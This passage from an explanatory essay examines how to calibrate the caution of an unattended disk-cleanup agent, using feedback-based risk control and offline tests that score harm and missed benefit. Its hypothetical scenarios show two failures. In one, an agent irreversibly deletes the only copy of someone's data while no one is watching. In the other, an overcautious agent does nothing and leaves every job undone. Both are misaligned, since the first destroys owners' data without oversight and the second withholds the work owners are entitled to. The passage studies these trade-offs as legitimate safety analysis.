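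The rule limits harm but doesn't guarantee benefit, as Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge. In another of their simulations, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt whose speed x runs from 0 to 1. It attempts about 10√x items per step and drops a fraction 0.2x of them. The rule held failures at the 5% target, about as well as a planner that knew the right speed in advance. By these formulas, that speed is 0.25, which gives about 4.75 successful picks per step. At full speed the robot would drop 20% of the items but make about 8 successful picks per step. Keeping failures at 5% therefore reduces output by about 40%.

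### Why feedback fails when nobody reports the losses

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe how to apply the rule to a choice among separate actions. The agent predicts the loss from each action and picks the most useful one whose predicted loss is within a limit. The limit falls as caution rises. If the limit gets low enough, the agent switches to a safe default.

Suppose the disk agent counts a loss of 1 whenever the owner misses the folders. The predicted loss is 0.10 for deleting, 0.08 for archiving and 0 for doing nothing. With a limit of 0.10, the agent deletes the folders. If the owner then reports a loss, the limit drops to 0.005. If the agent finds old folders every night and no further losses occur, it does nothing for 15 nights, archives for the next four, and then goes back to deleting.

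Under this schedule, the job fails on all 15 nights that the agent does nothing, yet the rule counts those nights as safe. On those nights the agent also learns nothing about whether deleting is harmful, because it doesn't delete anything. The limit rises only because time passes without a loss.

If failed jobs counted as losses, the default would no longer be safe. The agent would become as cautious as possible and still record a loss every night, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. Lekeufack and colleagues note that a safe decision isn't always available, and that showing one exists requires knowledge of the domain.

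The rule also needs somebody to observe the losses. If the owner reports one and then leaves for three weeks, the agent is deleting folders again by the twentieth night, and nobody is there to report the next loss. The designer has to decide what a missing report means:

- **Count it as no loss.** The agent becomes less cautious the longer nobody is watching.
- **Count it as a loss.** Caution rises by 0.095 a night, so after 14 nights of silence the agent needs 266 safe nights to return to its earlier level. Even the default seems harmful, so the guarantee fails.
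- **Leave the level unchanged.** The guarantee then covers only the nights with reports, but the agent can't grow bolder because its owner is away.

Leaving the level of caution unchanged is the most sensible choice for an unattended agent. Late reports of mistakes are a problem because the agent keeps acting at the old level until they arrive. An owner may look for a deleted folder only months later, after the agent has deleted many more.

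Even with perfect reports, the rule suits only small losses that recur. A 5% target allows 50 losses in 1,000 decisions, which may be acceptable for dropped items but not when each loss is the only copy of somebody's results. A 0.1% target would still allow one such loss, and the agent would learn of it only after the results were gone.

### Test the level before the owner leaves

A designer can use tests instead of feedback to choose the level of caution. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning an agent's caution means trying out each resulting policy, which their agent can't do because it has only a fixed set of records. A disk agent can try out each policy on a copy of the disk.

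This test uses the silent message tool and simulated clock from the earlier test design. The designer should vary when replies arrive: at once, after an hour, at 05:55, after 06:00 and never. Until a reply arrives, the agent cannot tell which run it is in. If its behavior at 02:00 depends on whether a reply will come later, something in the test is revealing that information. In some runs, the designer should withhold reports of losses to check that the agent's caution doesn't drift.

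The test should include some unfamiliar things that are dangerous to act on, some that are harmless and some that are useful. In the disk example, the folders could be the only copy of some data, or they could be clutter. In the useful case, the owner needs the folders in the morning, and using a new compression tool scores 9 because it frees the space and keeps them readable.

The designer then needs to score harm and missed benefit separately. Harm is how far the agent's score falls below that of doing nothing. Missed benefit is how far the best available score exceeds the agent's score or that of doing nothing, whichever is higher. Together they add up to the agent's regret. Three simple agents would get these results:

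| Agent | Only copy: harm / missed | Clutter: harm / missed | New tool: harm / missed | Failed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the new tool if there is one, otherwise deletes | 56 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Always archives | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Always does nothing | 0 / 11 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 13 | 3 of 3 |

An agent that does nothing causes no harm by definition, so the column for failed jobs is essential. Combining everything into one average would hide as much as leaving that column out. If the three cases occurred 2%, 90% and 8% of the time, the boldest agent would destroy an only copy on one night in fifty. It would still have the lowest average regret, at 1.34 points, compared with 3.9 for archiving and 13.86 for doing nothing.

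After running the test at several levels of caution, the designer can choose the least cautious level that keeps harm within the owner's tolerance. Lekeufack and colleagues give a version of their method for this. With n test cases and a target ε, the designer picks the boldest level at which the average loss in the test is no more than

ε − (1 − ε) / n

The expected loss on the next case is then at most ε. With 150 cases and a target of 5%, the observed failure rate can be at most about 4.4%, so the agent may fail in at most six cases. With a target of 1%, it may not fail in any of the 150. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases, even if the agent fails in none of them.

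The result assumes that a bolder setting never reduces the loss in any individual case. That holds if the designer counts only harm to the folders, but not if failed jobs count too, since a bolder agent finishes more jobs. The result also assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the test cases. If the owner's disk contains a kind of folder that the designer left out of the tests, the calculation gives no limit on the risk of deleting it. The agent should therefore still need a reply or a tested backup before any deletion that nobody can undo, whatever level the test supports.
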